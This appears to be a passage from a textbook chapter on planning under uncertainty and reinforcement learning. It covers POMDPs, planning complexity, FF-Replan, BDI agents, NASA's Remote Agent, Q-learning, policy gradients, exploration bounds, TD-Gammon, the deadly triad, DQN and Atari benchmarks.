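An optimal policy for an MDP is of little use to an agent that can't tell which state it is in. A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) adds observations, each with a probability that depends on the state and the last action. The agent keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it with Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Because the belief state summarises everything in the agent's history that helps to predict the future, it can serve as the state of a new MDP. The new MDP is much larger, though, because even two hidden states give infinitely many beliefs, one for each probability between 0 and 1.

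Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied methods from operations research to problems in which an agent cannot fully observe its situation. Their tiger puzzle became a standard example. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other, and each arrangement is equally likely. In the usual version, the agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the treasure door and a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85 per cent of the time.

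Opening a door immediately has an expected reward of −45. If the agent hears a growl on the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door still has an expected reward of −6.5. A second growl on the left raises the probability to 0.97 and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door to 6.7. If the second growl comes from the right, the probability returns to 0.5. The agent's belief therefore depends only on how many more growls it has heard on one side than on the other. The table gives the results for a single round without discounting, including the penalty for listening.

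| Lead at which the agent opens a door | Chance of finding the treasure | Average number of listens | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The agent does best by waiting for a lead of three. Listening is useful only because it changes what the agent knows. It doesn't move the tiger or bring the agent closer to the treasure, so a planner that assumed it already knew where the tiger was would never choose to listen.

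Larger POMDPs quickly become too hard to solve exactly. A four-step plan for the tiger problem must specify a first action and a response to every possible sequence of growls, which takes 15 choices. With three actions available for each choice, there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible plans. Approximate methods such as those in *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* compute values at a limited set of beliefs and use them to estimate the values at other beliefs. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a survey chapter, lists applications in robot navigation, grasping, medical treatment and spoken dialogue.

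### How much computation does an optimal policy take?

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy for an MDP is P-complete. This means a computer can find one in polynomial time, but using many processors in parallel most likely won't make it much faster. Without chance outcomes, parallel processors can solve the same problems very quickly.

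Polynomial time here means polynomial in the number of *states*. Thirty true-or-false facts can describe more than a billion states, and a PDDL file can list them on one page. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, no algorithm can always find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of a very compact description like this.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that the problem is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning, when the agent has partial observations and a limited number of steps. Even after unlimited computation beforehand, an agent with polynomial time and memory most likely couldn't carry out an optimal policy. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is only NP-complete, because a plan is then a single sequence of actions.

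Without a limit on the number of steps, it is *undecidable* whether any plan succeeds with more than a given probability, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* by adapting an earlier result about machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine accepts some string with more than a given probability, and a plan is a string whose symbols are actions. A program that tried longer and longer plans would eventually find a good enough one if it existed, but might otherwise search forever.

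The result also covers discounted infinite-horizon POMDPs, where no algorithm can always decide whether the best possible return exceeds a given threshold. This is less of an obstacle in practice, because discounting makes distant rewards add almost nothing to the return. An algorithm can ignore them and still compute the best possible return to any desired accuracy.

### FF-Replan and the 2004 competition

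An agent can also plan as if chance didn't exist, which takes much less computation. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that replaces each probabilistic action with a deterministic one and uses the planner FF to solve the resulting task. The program follows FF's plan until something unexpected happens, then calls FF again from the new state. Shakey had recovered from failed steps in much the same way.

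FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. Planners had 15 minutes to make 30 simulated attempts at each problem. Most of the other entrants solved MDPs, but the winning version of FF-Replan planned as if each action would always have its most likely outcome. This worked well in Blocksworld, where a dropped block lands on the table and the agent can pick it up again. It failed completely in a travel domain where each journey ends with an action that rarely succeeds and must be repeated. The most likely outcome of that action is that nothing happens, so FF-Replan could find no plan.

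A later version turns every possible outcome into a separate action, so it plans as if the agent could choose which outcome occurs. It reached the goal in all 30 attempts at the travel problem. Yoon and colleagues also ran it on the problems from the 2006 competition, which it had not entered, and it succeeded more often than the official winner in eight of the nine domains. In Blocksworld, however, another planner solved every problem with about half as many actions.

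Yoon and colleagues attribute these results largely to the choice of problems, in which optimism rarely led to failure. An exception from 2004 offered two routes, only one of which had spare tyres along the way, and a flat tyre without a spare ended the attempt. Each version of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, compared with 30 of 30 for one rival. On another problem, in which putting down a block could blow up whatever was underneath, the later version succeeded five times and the original three times. All the other planners, including those that took the probabilities into account, failed every time.

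### When replanning fails

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems require an agent to reason about probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions and retells one of their examples, in which a person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will put the ladder back up. Climbing down without it is quicker, but there is a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall.

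Both versions of FF-Replan would climb. The fall is not the most likely outcome, so the first version ignores it, and the second chooses the outcome in which the climber arrives safely. Replanning can't help after a fatal fall. An MDP solver with γ = 0.9 would call first and use the ladder one step later, because that has an expected return of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for climbing.

A problem is "probabilistically interesting" only if it has more than one path to the goal and the agent's choices affect which one it follows. It must also have a dead end that one action makes more likely than another, even though both actions could still lead to the goal. If every failure only delays the agent, or the agent can't influence the risk of a dead end, replanning is as likely to reach the goal as a full solution.

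Penalizing unlikely outcomes fixes the roof example, but not every problem. Suppose one action succeeds nine times in ten and is fatal otherwise, while another succeeds half the time and is harmless when it fails. A planner that looks for the single most probable successful path chooses the first action, even though an agent that kept trying the second would be certain to succeed eventually.

Yoon and colleagues proposed simulating each available action many times, using FF-Replan to choose every later action, and then taking the action with the best average result. A prototype did considerably better than FF-Replan alone on the 2006 exploding blocks problems. Monte Carlo tree search, described in a later section, extends this kind of simulation to many steps.

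Retrying can also fail when repeated attempts aren't independent. Hoffmann, Weber and Kraft (2012), in *SAP Speaks PDDL*, planned business processes from a model of 404 kinds of business object and 2,418 transactions at the software company SAP. One action checks whether an object's data are consistent. If the check fails, running it again on the same data will give the same result, so a replanner that plans only for success could repeat it forever. Hoffmann and colleagues instead adapted FF to produce *contingent* plans, which branch according to what happens. They kept FF-Replan's optimistic treatment of outcomes only as a heuristic to guide the search.

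### Keeping to a plan

Replanning takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. An agent may never get anything done if it reconsiders its plan after every step, but if it never does, it may keep pursuing a goal that is no longer possible.

*Belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents make this trade-off explicit. Their programs store beliefs (information about the current state), desires (outcomes they could pursue), and intentions (goals and plans they have committed to) as data structures. The idea draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that people form intentions partly because they can't constantly deliberate about everything. Commitment also lets an agent plan later actions around what it already intends to do.

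*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulation for studying such choices. A robot on a grid earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear unpredictably. Pollack and Ringuette could adjust both the robot and its environment, and they expected the best strategy to depend on the environment.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan, using a simplified Tileworld where the agent scored by reaching holes. A *bold* agent finished its current plan before making another, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step. Bold agents scored better when the world changed slowly, because they spent less time planning. When it changed quickly, cautious agents scored better because they were quicker to give up on holes that had disappeared and to notice new ones.

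Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 12 units, while a cautious one that plans before every step takes 30. If the hole closes after 20 units, only the bold agent reaches it in time. If it closes after 3, the bold agent keeps walking for another 9 units even though the hole is gone. Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it can't always know this without reconsidering. A compromise that takes little computation is to watch for a few specific events, such as the target disappearing.

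### Remote Agent on Deep Space One

In May 1999 NASA handed control of the spacecraft Deep Space One to Remote Agent, a program that combined planning, execution and diagnosis. Ground controllers normally sent the spacecraft detailed sequences of timed commands. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that the program's mission profile contained only two goals: to spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

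Remote Agent's planner turned these goals into a schedule of tasks. To determine the orbit, for example, the spacecraft had to photograph asteroids, so the planner added turns to point the camera at them. A second component, the executive, broke each task down into commands and checked their results. A third, Livingstone, dealt with hidden state by comparing the sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out which parts could be faulty. It then suggested a repair. If the repair failed, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

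The main run began on 17 May. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe how the team simulated a camera switch stuck on. Remote Agent couldn't turn the camera off as planned, so it made a new plan that left the camera on. But the next morning it failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule. The spacecraft was in no danger, but the controllers stopped the experiment with about 70 per cent of its objectives complete.

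The fault was in the executive. Two of its threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, had to exchange information in a particular order, and the programmers had left out the code that enforced that order. Each thread waited for the other. No action had failed, so nothing triggered a new plan. The same code had run thousands of times on the ground without this happening.

JPL, which ran the mission, presents the episode as a strength in its press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, because Remote Agent supplied clues that helped engineers find the bug. Nayak and colleagues, however, conclude from the bug that critical flight software needs formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Tests had exposed more than 800 bugs in six months, but not this one.

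Overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the remaining objectives. They also wrote a fix for the fault, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough and they judged that the fault was unlikely to recur in such a short run. The fault did not recur, but other software on the spacecraft failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence. Its record of the spacecraft's state was now wrong, but the error was harmless, and Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives.

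## How does an agent learn from reward?

A reinforcement learner that doesn't know the probabilities of outcomes tries actions, observes the rewards and states that follow, and adjusts its estimates or its policy. Each update rule fits on one line, but the agent also has to find the reward and, in most tasks, handle far more states than it can visit.

### Temporal-difference learning

*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning corrects an agent's estimates after every step. The alternative is to wait until a task ends, calculate the return, and correct the estimate for every state the agent passed through. In TD learning, when the agent moves from state s to s′ and receives reward r, it compares its old estimate V(s) with r + γV(s′), which uses more information because it includes one real reward. It then moves V(s) part of the way towards this second value. Using one estimate to correct another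 is called *bootstrapping*. Samuel's checkers program used a version of it in the 1950s, and Richard Sutton developed it into a general method in the 1980s.

*Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis in 1989, applies the idea to actions. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. The entry estimates the return from taking a and then acting as well as possible. After each step, the agent updates one entry:

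Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. The expression in square brackets is the *TD error*, and α is the *learning rate*, a number between 0 and 1. To act, the agent looks up the action with the highest entry, which also requires no world model.

Suppose the corridor robot again has no parcel and only has to reach cell 4, but its moves now always succeed. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every entry start at 0. In each run the robot happens to go straight from cell 1 to cell 4. In the first run, the first two moves change nothing, because they earn no reward and lead to cells whose entries are all 0. The last move earns a reward of 1, so its entry rises to 0.5. In the second run, the move from cell 2 leads to a cell where the best entry is 0.5, so the move's entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The entry for the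 last move rises to 0.75.

| Successful runs | Right from cell 3 | Right from cell 2 | Right from cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.450 | 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.619 | 0.253 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.890 | 0.766 |
| Correct value | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

As in value iteration, the values spread backwards from the goal, but here each run updates only the entries for moves the robot made.

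If each move always had the same outcome, a learning rate (α) of 1 would be fastest. A lower rate helps when outcomes vary. If the wheels slip one time in five, the correct value of moving right from cell 3 is 0.976. With α fixed at 0.5, a successful move would raise a correct entry to 0.988 and a slip would lower it to 0.927, so the entry would keep changing.

### What the convergence proof assumes

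Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to its optimal value with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions.
- The table has a separate entry for each action in each state.
- The rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

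The learning rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … meet the last condition. Their sum grows without limit, so the agent can correct any initial error. Their squares add up to about 1.64, so the later steps are small enough for chance variations to average out. A constant rate of 0.5 does not meet the condition, but the corridor entries still converge because moves that always succeed produce no chance variations.

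The proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state of one step, and the newest card lies on top of the deck. To take action a in state s, a player discards cards until one matches s and a, then tosses a coin whose chance of heads is the learning rate for that step. On heads, the player receives the reward on the card and moves to its next state, with only the older cards left. On tails, the player keeps searching down the deck. A player who reaches the bottom receives the initial table entry. Watkins and Dayan show that the agent's current entries are exactly the optimal values of this game, and that the game's probabilities approach the real ones as the deck grows.

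The cards don't have to come from one continuous run, or from a good policy. Q-learning is *off-policy*, which means it can learn the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. An *on-policy* method learns the values of the policy the agent is following, including any random moves. SARSA, an on-policy variant of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the update with the entry for the action the agent takes next.

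### Policy gradients and actor-critic methods

Q-learning is awkward when actions are continuous, such as setting a motor's voltage, because the agent must search for the action with the highest value at every step. A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy directly. The policy gives each action a probability that depends on parameters θ, and the agent changes θ in the direction that increases the expected return.

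Ronald Williams published a simple method of this kind, REINFORCE, in 1992. After the agent takes action a in state s and eventually collects return G, the update is

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters θ to make that action more likely. A larger return produces a larger change.

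The robot in the earlier example stands in cell 2 with the parcel and can either walk to cell 4 or run, with a one in ten chance of breaking the parcel if it runs. At γ = 0.95, the return is 0.903 for walking and either 0.95 or 0 for running, which averages 0.855. Suppose the robot walks with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is one half at θ = 0. From there, REINFORCE raises θ by 0.45α if the robot walks, lowers it by 0.475α if the robot runs successfully, and leaves it unchanged if the parcel breaks, because the return is 0. On average, θ rises by 0.012α, toward walking, the better choice, but a single trial can change it by about 40 times as much.

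Subtracting a *baseline* from G makes the updates less noisy. If the baseline is the average return, 0.879, walking raises θ by 0.012α, a successful run lowers it by 0.036α, and a breakage raises it by 0.44α. The variance of the updates falls by a factor of 20, but the average change is still 0.012α, because any baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action cancels out on average.

In longer tasks, changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, and an agent without a world model can't calculate that effect. The *policy gradient theorem*, which Sutton and colleagues presented in 1999, shows that it doesn't need to:

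∇J(θ) = Σ d(s) Σ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

J(θ) is the expected return, and ∇J(θ) is the direction that increases it fastest. The first sum is over states and the second is over actions. d(s) measures how often the agent visits s, with later visits counting for less, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and then following the current policy. The formula has no term for how d changes with θ. The agent visits states in these proportions when it follows its policy, so it can estimate the sum from its own experience. But it needs new experience after each change to the policy, and it may settle on a policy that is far from the best even though no small change would improve it.

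An *actor-critic* method combines a policy (the actor) with a value function learned by TD (the critic). The TD error takes the place of the return minus the baseline. Suppose the critic has learned the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1, 2 and 3. If the robot moves left from cell 2, the TD error is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17, so the actor makes that move less likely without waiting for the run to end. However, a critic with wrong values can push the policy in the wrong direction. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which appears in the next section, is an actor-critic method.

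### When random exploration fails

All these methods need the agent to find a reward before they can improve anything. A common way to search for one is *epsilon-greedy* exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes picks one at random. Until it finds a reward, all its estimates are equal and it acts entirely at random.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, describes a chain of states in which epsilon-greedy exploration works very badly. In each state, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead back to the start. The only reward is at the end of the chain. With S states and A actions, there is a probability of at least one half that epsilon-greedy exploration needs a number of tries that grows like A^S.

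Suppose a robot must choose correctly between two actions in each of 20 states in a row, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. If it acts at random, it needs about 2.1 million steps on average to finish. With 30 states, it needs about 2.1 billion. A robot that remembered which actions had sent it back would make at most one mistake in each state and finish the 20-state chain in at most 230 steps. To do this, it has to return deliberately to the states with untried actions.

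### E3 and R-max

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) presents an algorithm called E3, for "explicit explore or exploit", which counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state enough times to estimate the probabilities of their outcomes accurately, the state counts as *known*. The agent then builds a model of the known states, with one extra state to represent all the unknown ones.

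In a known state, the agent uses this model to make two plans, one to maximise reward within the known states and one to maximise the chance of leaving them. Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of these plans must be useful. If the best policy mostly stays within the known states, the agent can find a plan that does almost as well. If the best policy often leaves them, the agent has a good chance of leaving too and collecting new information. Because there are finitely many states, it can't keep discovering new ones forever.

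E3's guarantee uses these symbols:

- S is the number of states.
- H is the number of steps that matter, about 1/(1 − γ) with discounting. Without discounting, it is the time that a good policy needs to approach its long-run average reward.
- R is the largest possible reward.
- ε is the shortfall from the best return that the designer will accept.
- δ is the probability of failure that the designer will accept.

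With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent comes within ε of the best return after a number of steps polynomial in S, H, R, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) designed R-max for games as well as MDPs. It needs only one plan, based on a model that assigns the maximum reward to every action the agent hasn't tried often enough. If the agent follows the best plan in this optimistic model, it either collects nearly the best possible reward or reaches something unfamiliar and learns about it.

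In the proof, "often enough" means trying each action in each state at least (4SHR/ε)³ times. That is about 4.1 billion times for a four-cell corridor with H = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.1.

### UCRL2 and regret

E3 and R-max guarantee good performance eventually, but the agent may lose a lot of reward while it learns. *Regret* measures this loss as the total reward the best policy would collect in T steps at its long-run average rate, minus the total the learner actually collects. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves an upper bound on the regret of an algorithm called UCRL2. The algorithm picks the most favourable MDP consistent with the agent's experience so far and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It replans whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled.

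For rewards between 0 and 1, UCRL2's regret is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. D is the *diameter* of the MDP, the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the quickest policy, for the pair of states where this takes longest. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of T. Over four times as many steps the total roughly doubles, so the loss per step halves.

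Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better on every problem. For any algorithm, some MDP makes the expected regret at least

0.015 · √(D · S · A · T)

This holds if S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 times the base-A logarithm of S, and T is at least D · S · A. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(D · S).

Such bounds rarely guide the design of large systems because they must hold for the worst MDP of a given size. If the corridor robot can keep moving after it reaches cell 4, S = 4, A = 2 and D = 3. With δ = 0.05, UCRL2's upper bound on regret exceeds T, the most reward any learner could lose in T steps, until T reaches about 6.2 million.

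The bounds also treat every state as unrelated to every other. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) estimates that backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, so no agent could try every move in each of them even once. The lower bound shows that a cleverer general-purpose algorithm won't solve this. The designer has to assume something more about the problem, for example that similar positions have similar values. Large systems have borrowed mostly the optimism from this work, in the form of bonus rewards for visiting unfamiliar states, which a later section describes.

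### TD-Gammon

*Function approximation* replaces the table with a formula that calculates a value from a description of the state. The agent learns the formula's weights, so experience in one state also changes its estimates for others. The first major success of this approach was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM. It used a neural network, a formula built from layers of simple units, to estimate each side's chances of a normal win and of a win that counts double.

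The network chose the moves for both sides by scoring every legal move and taking the best. After each move, the program changed the weights w according to

w ← w + α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Yₜ is the network's estimate for the position after t moves, and ∇Yₜ is the direction of weight change that raises that estimate. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly a new error corrects the estimates for earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁.

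The network started with random weights, so it played randomly at first, and games that take people 50 or 60 moves could last thousands. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the number of pieces at each location played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from expert games and used features that Tesauro designed by hand. He added those features to the new network to produce TD-Gammon 1.0.

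In 1991, version 1.0 of TD-Gammon lost to three leading players by a total of 13 points over 51 games. The next version could look a move further ahead, and in 1992 it lost by 7 points over 38 games. Version 2.1 lost by a single point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. A win after one doubling of the stakes is worth at least two points, so one game could have reversed that result. The program's effect on experts is stronger evidence of its skill. For three opening rolls, nearly all of them had played the same risky move for 30 years. They abandoned it after TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another and some top players won tournaments with the new move.

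According to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, version 2.1 trained on 1.5 million games. Even at 100 positions per game, those games would cover fewer than two in every trillion possible positions. The network's estimates of a position's value were often off by a tenth of a point or more, which is enough to confuse a good move with a bad one. But the moves available in any one position lead to very similar positions, and Tesauro found that the network's errors on these were about the same, so it usually ranked the moves correctly.

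Similar programs for other games did less well. In 1995, Tesauro reported encouraging early results in chess and Go and a convincing win over a fairly strong Othello program, but nothing close to the level of the best human players. He pointed to several advantages of backgammon for this kind of learning. The dice lead the learner into varied positions, while a program that plays itself without any randomness may see only a narrow range of them and learn a very poor strategy that works against itself. The dice also make the chance of winning change gradually from one position to the next. Finally, even random play eventually finishes a game of backgammon, so the learner always receives a result.

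Simple rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" also work well in backgammon. The network learned these rules first, and they were enough for it to beat a typical human beginner. In chess and Go, the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it, so a program has no similarly simple rules to learn first.

### The deadly triad

TD-Gammon succeeded without a guarantee, since the proof for Q-learning requires a table. In 1995 Leemon Baird showed that learning can fail without one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes his example, a star of six states in which five outer states all lead to one inner state. When the learner calculates the states' values from shared weights and updates all six equally often, the weights grow without limit.

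*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a smaller example with two states. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. There is no reward, so the true value of both states is 0. The learner has a single weight w and estimates the value of state 1 as w and state 2 as 2w. The discount factor is 0.99.

If w starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate for state 1 is 1, but the discounted estimate for the next state is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The update therefore raises w to 1.098. This also raises the estimate for state 2, so the next update in state 1 has a higher target. An update in state 2 lowers w by only 0.4 per cent, because the estimate, 2w, is only slightly more than the target, 0.99 × 2w. It takes about 23 updates in state 2 to undo one in state 1.

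A learner that followed the process would pass through state 1 once and then stay in state 2, and w would shrink to 0. But if 99 of every 100 updates come from state 1, w grows more than 10,000-fold in 100 updates.

Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the *deadly triad*. In the two-state example, removing any one of the three solves the problem. With a table instead of function approximation, raising the estimate for state 1 would not change the estimate for state 2. Without bootstrapping, the learner would use the actual returns, which are all 0. With on-policy data, nearly all the updates would come from state 2.

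TD-Gammon learned from games played by the same policy it was evaluating, and the survey gives this as the reason it succeeded where Baird's learner failed. That can't be the whole explanation, because TD-Gammon's network was nonlinear. The guarantee for on-policy TD learning covers linear approximation, in which the estimate is a weighted sum of features, and John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1997 that on-policy learning can diverge with a nonlinear formula.

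### When is learning stable?

Recent theory has identified several conditions that keep the weights in linear Q-learning bounded. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) builds on a 2024 proof by Sean Meyn and leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent must choose actions partly at random, with better-looking actions more likely, and the formula for these probabilities must adjust to the size of the weights so that the agent never becomes completely greedy. This doesn't contradict Baird's example, where the distribution of the data stays fixed as the weights change. The result is weaker than convergence, because the paper shows only that the weights approach a bounded region, which may contain poor policies as well as good ones.

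Another approach is to compute the targets from an older copy of the weights, called a *target network*, and update the copy only occasionally. Deep Q-networks, which the next section covers, popularized this technique. It doesn't help in the two-state example, where w still nearly doubles in each round even if the learner keeps the target fixed until w settles. In *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) work out exactly when such methods converge for a fixed policy. They find that if some features duplicate information in others, more updates towards the same target can even cause divergence unless the designer also lowers the learning rate.

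*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) reports that linear Q-learning is guaranteed to be stable when it uses both a target network and *truncation*, which caps the estimates. It also reports that halving the error takes roughly four times as much experience. Some error always remains if the features can't represent the correct values.

The choice of features can also keep learning stable. In the two-state example, the instability starts because the estimate for state 2 is twice the weight, which doubles any error in the weight. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) instead uses approximations that work like averages. Averaging never increases the largest error, so each update still shrinks it, as in value iteration. Requiring this property narrows the choice of formulas.

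These linear results don't cover neural networks that learn their own features. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) examines a standard test problem with continuous states and finds that the correct Q-function has a structure that a neural network can't approximate accurately. On such a problem, learning can go wrong even if the designer deals with all three parts of the deadly triad.

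## What did deep neural networks change?

TD-Gammon's network had one hidden layer, and its input was a board encoding that Tesauro had designed. A *deep* network has several hidden layers and can start from raw input, such as the pixels of a screen. During training, it learns features like those that Samuel and Tesauro supplied by hand. Researchers combined Q-learning with deep networks without a proof that learning would converge, using a few techniques that kept it stable enough in practice.

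### The deep Q-network

A *deep Q-network* (DQN) is Q-learning with a deep network in place of the table. Researchers at DeepMind introduced a first version in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) described the full version in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. It plays games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, as follows:

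1. The program shrinks the screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four images. A single image would not be a state, because it does not show which way a ball is moving.
2. The network turns the stack into one Q-value for each available joystick action.
3. The agent chooses an action epsilon-greedily and repeats it for four frames.
4. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a *replay memory*, which holds the last million steps.
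5. After every fourth action, the program draws 32 stored steps at random and moves the network's estimates towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The Q-values in this target come from a target network.
6. After 10,000 of these updates, the program copies the current weights into the target network.

Replay memory addresses problems caused by training on frames in the order they arrive. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network trained this way would adapt to the last few seconds of play and lose what it had learned about the rest of the game. The policy also affects which data arrive. If moving left currently looks best, most new experience will come from the left of the screen.

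The target network deals with moving targets, the problem in the two-state example of the deadly triad. Successive screens look almost the same, so raising the estimate for one usually raises its target too. Keeping the target network fixed for 10,000 updates interrupts this loop. DQN still combines all three parts of the triad, however, because its replay memory contains data from older policies.

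Mnih and colleagues report that, in shorter training runs on Breakout, DQN scored 317 with both replay and a target network, 241 without the target network, 10 without replay and 3 with neither. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* also describes replay as critical to DQN's success.

Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same settings and about 38 days of play for each. They measured performance on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 100 per cent. DQN scored more than 75 per cent in 29 games, reaching 2,539 per cent in Video Pinball and 1,327 in Breakout. It scored only 13 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, 7 in Asteroids, 5 in Gravitar and 2 in Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very sparse, it scored 0.

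Most successors kept this design and improved its parts. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replays surprising steps (those with a large TD error) more often and outperformed uniform replay in 41 of 49 games. Rainbow (2017) combined six such improvements.

### From the Arcade Learning Environment to Agent57

The games came from the *Arcade Learning Environment*, an interface to an Atari emulator that Marc Bellemare and colleagues published in 2013. They chose Atari games because they are varied, people find them interesting, and the games' designers had no stake in any learning algorithm. A set of 57 games became the usual benchmark.

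Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to outscore the human tester on all 57 games. It learns 32 policies at once. Some mostly seek game points, while others also receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The policies have different discount factors, from 0.99 to 0.9999. At the start of each game, a separate procedure chooses one policy, favouring those that have recently scored well.

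The choice of discount factor matters most in Skiing, where the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.005 per cent of its value, so the agent has almost no reason to go through the gate. With γ = 0.9999, it counts for 90 per cent. An earlier agent that used 0.9999 in every game passed the human score in Skiing but became unstable across the full set of games.

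Agent57 passed the tester's score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. Scores depend heavily on the amount of training. In Alien, Agent57 averaged 3,094 points after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). Agent57's successor, MEME, scored 83,683 after 1 billion, so part of the training Agent57 needed was due to its algorithm rather than the game.

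The human baseline is also low, because the tester had practised each game for only about two hours. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) put human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400 per cent. An agent at 100 per cent is therefore well above a beginner but usually far below the best players. On a scale where the world record is 100 per cent, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2 per cent.

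Even this figure depended on favourable rules. The original emulator has no randomness, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Toromanoff and colleagues made the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, gave Rainbow all 18 joystick actions and removed the signal that it had lost a life. Its median fell to 2.6 per cent. This drop was nearly as large as the gap between Rainbow and DQN under equal rules.

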